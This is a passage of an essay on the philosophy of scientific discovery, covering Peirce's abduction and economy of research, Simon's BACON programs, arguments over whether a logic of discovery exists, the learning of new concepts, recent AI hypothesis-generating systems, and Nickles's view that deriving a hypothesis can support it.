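An obvious objection is that evolution would fit people to guess well about everyday matters, such as where a branch will fall, but not about quantum physics, since nobody's survival depended on having the right ideas about electrons. Peirce partly anticipated this. He expected that as physics moved away from the phenomena that had shaped the mind, its laws would seem less simple and instinct would help less. He even gave an example of his intuition failing on a familiar subject. If he had not known how many dimensions space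 has, he wrote, he would have tried two and then four, and would have been surprised to learn that the answer was three.

Physicists did make progress with atoms, but they relied heavily on what earlier physicists had learned. Ernest Rutherford modelled the atom on the Solar System, with light electrons circling a heavy nucleus as planets circle the sun. Under the correspondence principle, quantum quantities must approach the classical ones for large systems. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, discusses both as guides to which theories deserve work. Both guides came from tested theories of planets and ordinary objects, which fits Campbell's view that earlier trials shape later guesses. Instinct may have helped people begin doing physics, but it cannot explain most of their later success.

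Using instinct to justify abduction also has a problem, which Peirce himself had seen in 1883. He argued that if an inference works only because the mind is adapted to the world, it is not valid in itself, and its conclusions are probable because of an unstated premise about the mind. That premise is an empirical claim about how often people guess right, so a guess's credibility would depend on the guesser's hit rate, not on the form of the schema.

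### The economy of research

Peirce complained that proposals for hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes time, energy and money. He therefore wanted rules for deciding which guess to test first, based on what resources the test needs, how plausible the hypothesis is, and how the test would affect other work.

A hypothesis that is quick and easy to test can deserve to be tested first even when it is unlikely. Peirce's example was the decipherment of cuneiform, where scholars took up one or two hypotheses they had never thought likely and gained a good deal by quickly refuting them. He warned against relying too much on plausibility, because a hypothesis often seems likely only because it agrees with what people already think. Von Oppolzer's confidence in his own tripod is an example.

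A calculation with invented numbers shows how testing time and probability combine. Suppose a surveyor gives the rocking tripod a probability of 0.4 and needs 20 days to test it. The buoyancy error has a probability of 0.1 and takes 3 days to test. Each test gives a definite answer, and the surveyor stops after finding the cause.

- Testing the tripod first takes 20 days, plus 3 more in the 60% of cases where the tripod is not to blame. The expected time is 20 + 0.6 × 3 = 21.8 days.
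- Testing buoyancy first takes 3 days, plus 20 more in the 90% of cases where buoyancy is not to blame. The expected time is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21 days.

The surveyor should test the less probable hypothesis first. In general, under these assumptions, the best hypothesis to start with is the one with the highest probability per day of testing. The less probable hypothesis has 0.1/3, or about 0.033 per day, and the more probable one has 0.4/20, or 0.02.

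The order can change if one test includes part of another. Suppose the tripod test already includes all the air measurements needed to check buoyancy. Testing the tripod first then takes 20 days in total, which is better than 21. Peirce's rule for such cases was to prefer a hypothesis whose test would mostly have to be done anyway.

Peirce also considered what an inquirer would learn if the hypothesis failed. He wanted hypotheses with a good "leave", the billiards term for the position of the balls after a shot, which determines how easy the next one is. Someone who suspects that a quantity follows y = a + bx² might do better to try y = cx first, because the simpler formula's errors are easier to interpret.

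Peirce tried this on the chemical elements. He assumed, as a first approximation, that atomic weights rise by 2.5 at each step from potassium, at 39. Tellurium should then have weighed 121.5, but chemists had measured 127.5. He inferred from such excesses that undiscovered, heavier elements were contaminating the samples. The accepted value for tellurium is now about 127.6, so contamination was not the cause. The simple hypothesis made the discrepancy easy to see, but Peirce still had to guess the explanation.

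Peirce recommended breaking a hypothesis into its smallest parts and testing one at a time, as good players do in the game of twenty questions. If each answer halves the possibilities, 20 answers can pick out one object from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. He reckoned that fewer than a million objects are well known to everyone, so skilful players should always win. Scientists have no fixed list of possibilities, and they can't tell whether a question halves the possibilities without some idea of what they are.

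Peirce had first worked out the economy of research for measurements, where he could make it exact. Let *r* be the probable error of a result, the amount that its actual error is as likely as not to exceed. He defined the *economic urgency* of further work as the usefulness of a small improvement divided by its cost, and derived the formula

urgency = (*h*/*k*) × *r*⁴ / √(*a* + *r*²).

Here *h* reflects the value of the effort that better knowledge would save, *k* reflects the cost of the investigation, and *a* is a constant. Urgency varies roughly as *r*³ when the error is large and as *r*⁴ when it is small, so halving the error makes further work 8 to 16 times less urgent. Peirce concluded that new money should mostly go to new fields. Fischer notes that Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer read Peirce's account as being about data, not hypotheses. That fits the early work, but in his later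 discussion of abduction Peirce explicitly lists economy among the considerations for choosing a hypothesis.

### Reasons to test and reasons to believe

Peirce's schema ends with a "reason to suspect", which could mean a weak reason to believe the hypothesis or a reason to spend time on it. Tomis Kapitan, in The Commens Encyclopedia, treats choosing a hypothesis as practical inference, or reasoning about what to do. He argues that the steps of abduction are then familiar deductive and inductive reasoning, so no third kind of logic is needed.

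Recent philosophers of science have developed this distinction under the heading of pursuit. They note that a new theory has usually had fewer tests than its established rival, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new one could catch up. In 1977 Laudan proposed a separate standard for pursuit, by which it is always rational to pursue the research tradition that is currently solving problems fastest. John Dalton's atomic theory, for example, faced serious difficulties and a well-established rival, but it gave chemists a productive programme of determining atomic weights.

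Fischer objects that a new theory has no record of solving problems, so Laudan's standard cannot explain why the first scientists to take it up did so. A theory's past rate of solving problems may also be a poor guide to its future rate. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, but that does not settle what a more powerful collider would find.

Other proposals concern the work a theory gives scientists to do. Laurie Anne Whitt counts a good analogy as a reason to pursue a theory when scientists understand the analogy's source well and have not yet explored all the similarities. Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the Solar System met both conditions, since astronomers understood planetary motion and the comparison suggested which quantities in the atom to work out. The analogy was worth pursuing even though electrons turned out not to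 follow orbits as planets do.

Will Fleisher calls such considerations *inquisitive reasons*, reasons that concern successful inquiry without necessarily being evidence. Ease of testing, for example, is a good reason to test a theory, but false theories can be easy to test too. Fleisher excludes reasons that help inquiry in the wrong way. A scientist who works better after eating sandwiches might choose a laboratory because it is near a sandwich shop, but Fleisher considers this reason too weak to count in favour of the theory studied there. Fischer replies that a large enough effect on productivity would count, but as a reason to work in that laboratory, not as a merit of the theory.

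The reasons for accepting a theory and the reasons for investigating it can conflict. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, much of the research pointed to stomach acid as the cause, so accepting their theory would have been premature, but it was still worth investigating. A well-established theory, however, may leave little further research to do. Thomas Nickles's example is David Hilbert's work on the theory of invariants, which ended a research programme in mathematics, whereas the discovery of DNA's structure opened a new field.

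Fischer sets out an economic version of this idea, descended from Peirce's. The worth of pursuing a project is its expected gain in knowledge minus its cost:

PW(*R*) = EEG(*R*) − C(*R*).

The expected gain is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the bacterial theory had a 5% chance of being right and would be worth 100 units if it was, while further work on the acid theory had a 90% chance of a result worth 3 units. If each project used resources worth 2 units and failure was worth nothing, the expected gain would be 5 − 2 = 3 units for the bacterial theory and 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 for the acid theory. It would then make sense to pursue the bacterial theory even though it was probably false.

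Real decisions seldom allow such a calculation. Nobody has a common unit for knowledge and money, and scientists often cannot list the possible outcomes of basic research, let alone give them probabilities. Jamie Shaw cites studies suggesting that reviewers can predict a project's success to some degree over less than five years, but not over longer periods. He concludes that proposals without a practical deadline should all count as equally promising. Fischer thinks this goes too far, partly because basic research has deadlines of its own. A long gap between particle colliders, for instance, could leave young physicists without experiments to train on. Fischer defends the formula mainly as a way to organise the discussion. It also helps with some simple choices, such as preferring the cheaper of two projects with the same expected gain.

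A consequentialist about evidence can accept nearly all of this, because a reason to pay for a test is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. But the economic calculation uses probabilities that someone has to estimate before the test. In the pendulum example, the surveyor has not yet run the tripod test, so the figure of 0.4 for the tripod must come from another source. It could come from the theory of elasticity, experience with other stands, or Baeyer's record as a judge of instruments.

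## The view that generation can be made a procedure

An inquirer can use Peirce's rules to choose which guess to test first, but someone still has to supply the guesses. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and computer scientist, thought people produce them by a procedure that a computer can also carry out. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) argue that discovery needs no special theory, because scientists use the same methods as anyone solving a puzzle. They criticise philosophers for starting with a theory that comes "from the brain of Zeus or some other unexamined source".

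### Discovery as a search

In Simon's account, someone solving a problem searches a *problem space*. In *The Search for Regularity* (1984), Langley, Zytkow and colleagues define a problem space by its starting states and its *operators*, the moves that turn one state into another. The searcher also needs a way to choose the next move and a way to recognize the goal. In a maze, for example, the starting state is the entrance, the operators are steps, and the goal is the exit. A heuristic such as "prefer paths that head towards the exit" saves effort, though it sometimes leads to a dead end.

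Simon's group tested this idea with BACON, a series of programs that look for laws in tables of measurements. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe its three basic rules:

- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, calculate their product.
- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

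Suppose three planets are at distances *D* of 1, 4 and 9 units from the sun, and take times *P* of 1, 8 and 27 units to orbit it.

| Quantity | Planet 1 | Planet 2 | Planet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| *P* | 1 | 8 | 27 |
| *D*/*P* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| *D*²/*P* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *D*³/*P*² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and its orbital period, *P*, rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. Because *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, the program multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. The program reaches the squares and cubes by repeated multiplication and division, whereas Whewell had said that Kepler had to supply them himself.

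The first two rules are heuristics that narrow the search. If each exponent can be any whole number from −3 to 3, there are 48 ways to combine *D* and *P*, which a computer could try one after another. With five quantities there are 16,806. The program still has to search, because more than one rule may apply. *D* and *D*²/*P* also rise together, for instance, but dividing the second by the first only gives *D*/*P* again.

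Simon and colleagues call procedures like this *weak methods* because they require little knowledge of the subject. Experts have strong methods, fitted to their own field, and can often calculate an answer without searching. Nobody has strong methods for a subject nobody yet understands. Simon's group drew the odd conclusion that scientists doing routine work resemble experts, while those revolutionizing a field resemble novices.

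In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), Simon also tried to explain flashes of insight as simply recognition, as when a chess player sees a familiar pattern. His example from his own work was how often words occur in a book. About half of the different words occur exactly once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. Simon looked for a formula and found that the share of words occurring *i* times is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). He then recognised a pattern that he associated with probability problems, and looked for a random process that would produce it. He admitted that he remembered the details only sketchily, so the story is weak evidence of how he found the answer.

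Simon provides better evidence that a search of this kind can succeed. In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, he reports that four of fourteen college students rediscovered Kepler's third law when they received the figures without being told what they were, so they cannot have relied on astronomy. But the students and BACON both started with two columns of numbers that someone else had chosen, while Kepler had to decide which quantities to compare. Langley and colleagues acknowledge that the programmer supplies BACON's variables.

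Simon thought that scientists find variables, instruments and even problems by searching other problem spaces. That may be right, but BACON's success does not show it, because BACON searched only for data and laws. Simon called science "a gambling game" and claimed only that a good theory of discovery could improve a scientist's chances.

### Positing a quantity that nobody measured

Kepler's third law relates quantities that astronomers had measured. Many laws involve quantities that are harder to observe, and a later program, BACON.4, could introduce some of these. Suppose it has readings of the electric current through each of three wires when connected, one at a time, to each of three batteries.

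| | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Battery B | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Battery C | 9 | 12 | 15 |

"Wire 1" and "battery A" are labels, so the program can't multiply or divide them. In such cases it gives each labelled object a number, which Simon's group called an *intrinsic property*. The program proceeds as follows:

1. With battery A, the current differs from wire to wire. The program gives each wire a number equal to its current, so the wires get 3, 4 and 5. A physicist would call this number the wire's conductance.
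2. With battery B, the program compares the new currents with the numbers it has stored. The ratios 6/3, 8/4 and 10/5 are all 2. With battery C, the ratios are all 3.
3. The ratio differs from battery to battery, so the program gives each battery a number too. The batteries get 1, 2 and 3, which are their voltages in suitable units.
4. Every current in the table now equals the battery's voltage multiplied by the wire's conductance, which is Ohm's law.

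An earlier version of the program had already found a form of this law, as Langley reports in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*. The later result is interesting because nobody gave the program figures for conductance or voltage.

The law has empirical content even though the program chose some numbers to fit the data. The first row has to fit, because the program took the conductances from it, and one reading in each of the other rows fixes that battery's voltage. But the other four readings could have contradicted the law. If battery B had given 6, 8 and 11, no single voltage would have fitted all three wires. Langley and Zytkow likewise distinguish relations that hold by definition from relations that have empirical content. Jantzen (2016), in *Discovery without a 'logic' would be a miracle*, uses a similar example and calls the law tautological as far as the existing data go, which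 is too harsh.

A fourth wire provides a new test. Suppose it carries a current of 12 with battery B. Its conductance must then be 12/2 = 6, so it should carry 6 with battery A and 18 with battery C. If it carries 7 with battery A, either Ohm's law fails for this wire or something else has changed, such as the wire's temperature.

Simon and colleagues explain the concept of mass in a similar way. When two blocks joined by a stretched spring are free to move, they accelerate in opposite directions, and the ratio of their accelerations is always the same for that pair. An experimenter could keep a list of these ratios, with up to 100 entries for ten blocks. Giving each block a mass replaces the list with ten numbers. It also implies that if the ratio is 2 for blocks X and Y, and 3 for Y and Z, it must be 6 for X and Z, a constraint that the list alone does not impose.

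BACON.4 had no good way to find where a law stops holding. Joseph Black's law for the temperature of a mixture, for example, fails when one of the substances freezes or boils. A successor called FAHRENHEIT looked for such limits by taking larger and larger steps until the law failed, then narrowing down where it failed. People still had to decide what to mix and what to measure.

### Turning a test into a generator

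Popper thought that logic applies to testing hypotheses but not to producing them. In 1987 the philosopher Kevin Kelly proved that a computer that can do either can do both, provided that the test meets a certain condition. Jantzen uses Kelly's result to answer those who think all the interesting work is in testing.

Kelly's simplest illustration is squaring a number. To find the square of 12, someone could test 0, 1, 2 and so on until 144 passed, but multiplying 12 by 12 is much easier. The same task can therefore be done by repeated guessing and testing or by calculating the answer directly.

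The general result concerns any standard that relates hypotheses to evidence, such as "fits these data to within 1%". Kelly requires the standard to be *recursively enumerable*, meaning that some program eventually accepts every hypothesis that meets the standard and never accepts one that doesn't. The program may run forever on an unsuitable hypothesis instead of rejecting it.

A program that tests the first hypothesis until it gets an answer may never reach the second, because the test may never finish. To avoid this, the program can run one step of the test on the first hypothesis, then two steps on each of the first two, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. It will never put forward a hypothesis that fails to meet the standard, and if any hypothesis on the list meets it, the program will eventually find one.

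A generator can also be converted into a test. If the generator eventually lists every suitable hypothesis, someone can test a particular hypothesis by waiting for it to appear, but the wait never ends if the hypothesis is unsuitable.

Different versions of BACON used the two approaches. BACON.4 used patterns in the data to decide which formula to build. BACON.6 started with formulas the user suggested and tried values of 1, 0 and −1 for their constants. It then adjusted the constants in smaller and smaller steps, keeping the versions that best matched the data. Langley and colleagues note that BACON.6 used the data only to test hypotheses, which made it less sensitive to measurement errors.

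Kelly's proof puts no limit on how long the search may take, and a procedure that needs a billion years is useless to a chemist. The proof also applies only to standards that a program can check. A program can sometimes check whether a hypothesis fits the data collected so far, but it can't check whether the hypothesis is true, because that data doesn't settle what future experiments will show. The proof therefore refutes the claim that a procedure for producing hypotheses is impossible in principle, but leaves open whether scientists have a good one.

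### The argument that there must be a method

Jantzen argues that they do. He defines a logic of discovery as a computable procedure that takes the data and theories available at a given time and usually produces hypotheses that fit those data and also predict new data, at least for a while. The procedure doesn't have to test these hypotheses. He judges it by how often it succeeds, just as statisticians judge a method for constructing confidence intervals by how often the intervals contain the true value.

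His argument starts from the number of possible hypotheses. Suppose theories predict the mass of a new particle, and any value within a certain interval would be close enough. There are infinitely many other intervals of the same length. If equally many possible theories predict a value in each interval, the share of theories that get the mass right is zero. A theory that introduces new quantities also has to get the relations between them right. Yet scientists find successful theories of this kind after only a few attempts, so they can't be guessing at random.

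One reply is that scientists guess from a short list, since they ignore theories that are too complicated or that contradict what they already know. Jantzen answers that random guessing works only if the list already contains a high proportion of good theories. Drawing up such a list by luck would be as much of a miracle as guessing the right theory by luck.

Another reply is that each field has its own heuristics. Physicists, for example, sometimes start with a change that doesn't affect a theory's predictions when it is made everywhere at once, then look for a theory whose predictions also stay the same when the change varies from place to place. This has worked often enough to be worth trying again. But Jantzen asks how physicists found a heuristic that works. If they chose it at random, its success would again be a miracle. If they used a rule for choosing heuristics, the same question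 arises about that rule. Each rule in the series has to cover more subjects than the last, so he concludes that the series leads to a general procedure that doesn't depend on any particular subject.

Jantzen also considers whether scientists might combine a procedure with some chance. A computer could imitate the chance part with pseudorandom numbers, which come from a fixed calculation but look random, so the whole process would still be computable. He leaves open only the possibility that human minds do something no computer can.

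### How many hypotheses, and how many successes?

The claim that good hypotheses have a share of zero is the weakest part of this argument. It rests on comparing the length of an interval with that of an infinite line. This comparison doesn't give the probability that anyone's guess is right, because no probability distribution can give the same probability to each of the infinitely many equal intervals that make up the line. Those probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, when they must add up to 1.

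Real guesses come from a narrower range. Suppose earlier experiments show that a particle's mass lies between 100 and 1,000 units, and any answer within 5 units is close enough. A random guess has about a 1 in 90 chance of success, and 100 independent guesses have about a two-thirds chance of including at least one right answer. People also have to write their hypotheses down, and there are about 590 trillion strings of ten symbols from an alphabet of 30. A computer testing a million a second could test them all in under 19 years.

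Jantzen could reply that the range and the alphabet must have come from somewhere, and that their source is part of the method. But then the method includes the ordinary knowledge that scientists inherit from earlier work. Popper and Laudan never denied that scientists have such knowledge.

The other main premise is that scientists succeed after few attempts. Jantzen relies on the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argued in 1980 that a strikingly high proportion of scientists' hypotheses succeed. That proportion depends on which ideas count as attempts, as the disputes over Kepler and Darwin show, and many failures leave no record. Measured hit rates would be better evidence than impressions from history. Jantzen also counts a theory as successful if it predicts well for a while, a low standard that Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy would meet. A low standard raises the number of successes but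 makes each one less surprising.

Campbell's theory suggests a different end to the regress. People might find good heuristics gradually if a partly correct heuristic works better than a wrong one. For example, a lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, a thief can open it in at most 40 tries without any prior rule about which combinations are likely.

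A computer could also carry out this search, so Jantzen could call it a logic of discovery. But it works only on locks that click when part of the combination is right. Similarly, the success of a general search for heuristics depends on whether partly correct answers in the subject get better results than wrong ones, and theorems about learning limit how general a successful method can be. The regress gives no reason to expect a procedure that works on every subject.

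Even if Jantzen is right, he has shown only that some procedure describes how scientists guess, and he does not try to say what that procedure is. A chemist's brain might carry out a procedure that nobody can write down or teach. Whewell could accept that, because he denied only that there could be an art of discovery.

### The objection from new concepts

Critics of a logic of discovery have often accepted that a machine could find laws like Kepler's. In 1966 Carl Hempel argued that finding new concepts is harder. Scientific theories usually contain terms that do not occur in descriptions of the evidence, so a mechanical routine would have to invent the concepts those terms express. Laudan likewise accepted that procedures could find observable regularities, but not theories of "deep structure", whose central concepts correspond to nothing observable. The philosopher James Woodward added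 in 1992 that regrouping old variables would never have led from the medieval idea of impetus, a force that keeps a moving body going, to the principle of inertia.

BACON.4 is a partial answer to Hempel. Nobody used conductance in recording the currents, and the program didn't obtain it from a formula relating quantities it already had. But the program could introduce only numbers belonging to labelled objects, so it had no way to propose that electrons move through the wire.

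Other programs introduce hidden causes. Jantzen describes one that starts from the assumption that, among patients with the same disease, one symptom gives no information about another. If two symptoms still tend to occur together, the program may add an unobserved factor that affects both. It scores many such models on how well they fit the data, with a larger penalty for those with more adjustable numbers. This is closer to what Hempel asked for, although a person still has to work out what the factor is.

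Some famous theoretical ideas also look as if they could have come from a rule. In beta decay, an atomic nucleus gives off an electron whose energy varies, though physicists expected it to be fixed. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries off the missing energy. The rule would be to propose an unseen carrier whenever a conserved quantity seems to go missing.

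Such rules are easier to state after someone has succeeded. Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, Neptune, which astronomers then found. He later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier could not have known from the rule "propose an unseen body" alone that it would work for Uranus and fail for Mercury.

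A program called AM came closer to inventing a series of concepts. Douglas Lenat gave it about 100 basic ideas, such as sets and equality, with operations for generalising, specialising and combining them. According to Langley and Zytkow, it reached multiplication, the natural numbers, the primes and the theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed much of this success to the programming language Lenat had chosen, Lisp, in which small changes to a definition often gave another meaningful piece of mathematics.

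### Can anyone learn a new concept?

In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general argument, which applies to people as well as programs. Psychologists often studied how people learn concepts by showing them cards and telling them which ones belonged to a made-up category, such as "miv". Suppose the mivs are the red, round cards. A participant might first suspect that all red cards are mivs, see a red square that isn't one, and then try "red and round".

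The participant could do this only because they already had the concepts *red* and *round*. Fodor argued that the same is true whenever someone learns a concept by testing hypotheses. To consider the hypothesis that "miv" means red and round, a learner must be able to represent that meaning. Learning may attach a new word to a combination of old concepts, but it can't produce a concept that the learner could not express before. Fodor concluded that our basic concepts, those that are not combinations of others, are innate.

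If Fodor is right, nobody can acquire the concept of an electron by testing hypotheses about electrons, unless they can already express it using earlier concepts. This threatens BACON less than it may seem to. The program's language could already express *D*³/*P*², but the program could find that formula without its programmers having thought of it. A general programming language can express every computable relation between measurements, almost all of which nobody has considered. For scientists, finding a useful combination may be harder than being able to express it. Fodor's argument is more troubling for concepts that seem to be more than combinations of old ones.

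The psychologist Susan Carey argues that people can learn such concepts. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, she uses "bootstrapping" for learning that creates more powerful ways of representing things than the learner had at the start. One of her examples is the concept of number, which mathematicians extended from the positive whole numbers to zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as pi.

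Carey's best-known case is how children learn to count. Many two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" as they would a rhyme. But if an adult asks for three toys, they may hand over a random handful. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". They can perceive very small sets exactly and compare larger ones roughly, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven things.

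At this stage, the later number words are placeholders. The child knows their order but not which quantities they stand for. Carey proposes that the child then sees an analogy between moving to the next word in the list and adding one thing to the set. Once the child applies this to the whole list, they can work out what "seven" means without having to test the hypothesis that it means seven.

Critics reply that the child needs the idea of adding one to see the analogy, so the child may already have had the crucial concept. In 2006 the psychologist Lance Rips and two colleagues added that the child's evidence fits other number systems too, including one that starts again at one after reaching ten. Carey can say that a child who understands adding one to two things does not yet have a concept of seven, let alone of numbers without end. But her account doesn't explain why the child, who has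 to guess how to extend the pattern, guesses correctly.

Scientists can create placeholders with mathematics, rather than learning a list of words from adults as children do. Max Planck introduced a new constant in 1900 to obtain a formula for the radiation from hot bodies, and physicists spent years working out what it implied about energy. BACON.4's conductance is a placeholder in this sense, because it has a place in an equation before anyone has said what it measures. This makes the program's achievement more relevant to the growth of theories than Hempel's objection implies, though BACON.4 could not interpret the number.

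### Programs and new concepts in 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether programs can form new theoretical concepts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes AM and its successor EURISKO as early attempts to make a machine change the language in which it represents things. King thinks nobody yet knows how a machine can do this and invent concepts that its designers did not specify. He isn't sceptical about automated science in general, since he built Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes and made new discoveries.

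Much of the recent debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) discuss this debate using a sketch that Albert Einstein drew in a 1952 letter. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the basic principles of a theory, and that scientists reach them by an intuitive jump. In *LLMs Can't Jump*, Tom Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding regularities and increasingly good at deduction, but cannot make this jump. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that this claim is disputed, because a system called Co-Scientist has produced hypotheses and laboratories have confirmed some of their predictions. That counts against the view that language models are generally unable to produce good hypotheses. It is weaker evidence that they can form new concepts, since a successful hypothesis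 can consist entirely of familiar ones.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a more direct test: give a program all the scientific data available up to 1905 and see whether it discovers special relativity. For the test to be fair, the program must have learned nothing from later texts. The paper presents the objection that language models only recombine what they have learned, whereas Einstein had to abandon existing concepts. This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Einstein also kept the principle of relativity and the constant speed of light. He gave up the assumption that two events are simultaneous for everyone or for no one. A search can include an operator that drops an assumption, but it is hard to know which one to drop and what to replace it with.

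*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a program that breaks published papers into small units of method and searches for combinations that make sense but are unlikely to occur to researchers. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) describes a program that builds theories from published research. Its designers checked those theories against 4,554 later papers. Both programs could produce valuable hypotheses without meeting Hempel's demand, because a surprising combination need not contain a new concept.

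*Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites work by Ramji and colleagues suggesting that AI systems can develop and use abstract concepts that people did not supply and do not immediately understand. According to the paper, however, AI is most effective within research programmes that human scientists design and direct. A concept that nobody can state can still improve a program's predictions, but scientists would find it hard to use in their own theories.

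Mathematics may offer a clearer case. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe an AI-generated proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Independent researchers found that a computer could process the code within hours, but they expect that people may need years to understand it. Lean requires every new term to be defined using existing terms, so on Fodor's view the proof contains nothing that its starting language could not express. Mathematicians may still find definitions in it that nobody had thought of and want to use them elsewhere.

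## The view that the route to a hypothesis can support it

Since the 1980s Thomas Nickles has argued that the way scientists reach a hypothesis can support it, as tests can. In his view, they often have good reason to believe a claim because they can derive it from what they already know. If only tests could support a hypothesis, a procedure like BACON's could save scientists time but would give them no reason to believe what it produces.

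### Reasoning towards a hypothesis

Nickles (1989), in *Truth or Consequences?*, calls consequentialism about evidence the "Central Dogma" of confirmation theory. Philosophers have long argued over whether predicting a new fact supports a hypothesis more than explaining a known one. Nickles thinks the two are equally good, but he objects that the debate considers only reasoning from the hypothesis to the data. Scientists also reason from data and established results to a hypothesis, and he holds that this provides support too, which he calls *generative justification*.

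A simple case is weighing a full jar, then the empty jar, and subtracting to get the weight of the contents. The answer is about as trustworthy as the two weighings, even before anyone tests it separately.

The support depends on the claim's *discoverability*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as whether researchers could have derived the claim if they had known what is known now. Nobody has to have first reached it that way. Nickles (1985), in *Beyond Divorce*, used this idea to reframe the debate with Laudan, who had attacked the claim that a method gives hypotheses special weight merely by generating them. If one chemist works out a structure and another dreams of it, a derivation from established facts supports both proposals equally. Nickles can therefore agree with Laudan that it makes no difference which chemist had the dream, and still deny that only tests can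 support a hypothesis.

Discoverability is less useful to a chemist who has no hypothesis yet, since people often construct the derivation only once they know its conclusion. Established results may also leave several candidates, and a derivation is complete only when its premises leave one. The counts of chlorine compounds, for example, fitted both Kekulé's ring and Ladenburg's prism.

### Newton's inverse-square law

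Newton's derivation of the law of gravity from the motions of the planets is nearly complete. The version for circular orbits needs only a little algebra. As before, *D* is a planet's distance from the sun and *P* is the time it takes to complete an orbit.

1. The planet travels a distance of 2π*D* in time *P*, so its speed is 2π*D*/*P*.
2. A body moving in a circle at constant speed accelerates towards the centre at a rate equal to its speed squared, divided by the radius. For the planet this is 4π²*D*/*P*².
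3. By Kepler's third law, *P*² = *kD*³, where *k* is the same for every planet.
4. Substituting for *P*² gives an acceleration of 4π²/(*kD*²), which falls as the square of the distance.
5. By Newton's second law of motion, force equals mass times acceleration. The sun's pull on each kilogram of a planet therefore also falls as the square of the distance.

The three planets in the earlier example had distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Their values of *D*/*P*² are 1, 1/16 and 1/81, as the law requires.

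Kepler's third law comes from observation, and the formula for acceleration in a circle is geometry. But the conclusion depends most on Newton's ideas about motion. He assumed that a body left alone keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed, so a planet needs a force only to bend its path. Kepler thought the sun had to push the planets along. If a planet's speed is proportional to that push, the same figures lead to a different law. The push would be proportional to *D*/*P*, whose values are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so it would be inversely proportional to the square root of the distance.

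The derivation also assumes that a planet's acceleration depends only on its distance from the sun, not on which planet it is. Otherwise, comparing Mars with Jupiter would not show how the pull changes with distance. Newton had a separate argument that used one planet at a time. If the force departed from an inverse-square law, the long axis of the planet's elliptical orbit would slowly turn. Astronomers had seen almost no sign of this.

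A consequentialist could reverse the reasoning, deduce Kepler's third law from the inverse-square law, and count this as a successful test. That would show that the inverse-square law fits, but not that other force laws fail. Newton's derivation also rules out the other laws. If the pull were inversely proportional to the cube of the distance, for instance, *P* would be proportional to *D*², and the planet at distance 4 would take 16 units of time instead of 8. Newton didn't have to think of each rival to exclude it. This is an advantage over the early modern method of hypotheses, in which the strength of a case depended on which rivals anyone had thought of.

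The advantage depends on the premises, because a derivation can pass on only the support that they have. Anyone can turn the guess that the sun's pull follows an inverse-square law into a valid deduction from Kepler's third law by adding the premise that if Kepler's law is true, so is the guess. But that premise is no better supported than the guess. Newton's laws of motion were better premises because experiments with pendulums and collisions independently supported them.

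Kepler's third law isn't exactly true either. In Newton's theory the planets also pull on the sun, so Jupiter, with about a thousandth of the sun's mass, should have a value of *D*³/*P*² about a thousandth higher than the law allows. The physicist Pierre Duhem objected in 1906 that Newton could not have deduced his theory from laws that the theory contradicts. His objection rules out a strict proof, but a nearly true premise can still support a nearly true conclusion. For example, if *P* varies as *D*ⁿ, the acceleration varies as *D* to the power 1 − 2*n*, so Kepler's value of 1.5 for *n* gives a power of −2, and 1.501 would give −2.002.

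Small errors can still matter. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity varies inversely with distance to the power of about 2.00000016, instead of 2, which would explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Kepler's third law could not rule out so small a change.

### Plausibility arguments

Scientists can rarely derive a hypothesis this completely. More often, what they know makes it plausible without proving it. McLaughlin (1982) argues in *Invention and Induction* that such plausibility arguments link inventing a hypothesis to appraising it, and that Laudan ignored them.

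In Peirce's pendulum example, a surveyor who knows that a light stand bends more easily than a heavy one has a reason to think of the tripod when the measurements disagree. That knowledge is also a reason to consider a rocking tripod a more probable cause than the influence of the planets.

Laudan could answer that a plausibility argument is an early part of appraisal. The argument has the same force if a colleague thinks of it a week later, and a dream can suggest a ring structure without making that structure more plausible. This reply is fair as far as the history of an idea goes, but it gives up the claim that a hypothesis gets support only from its own tested consequences.

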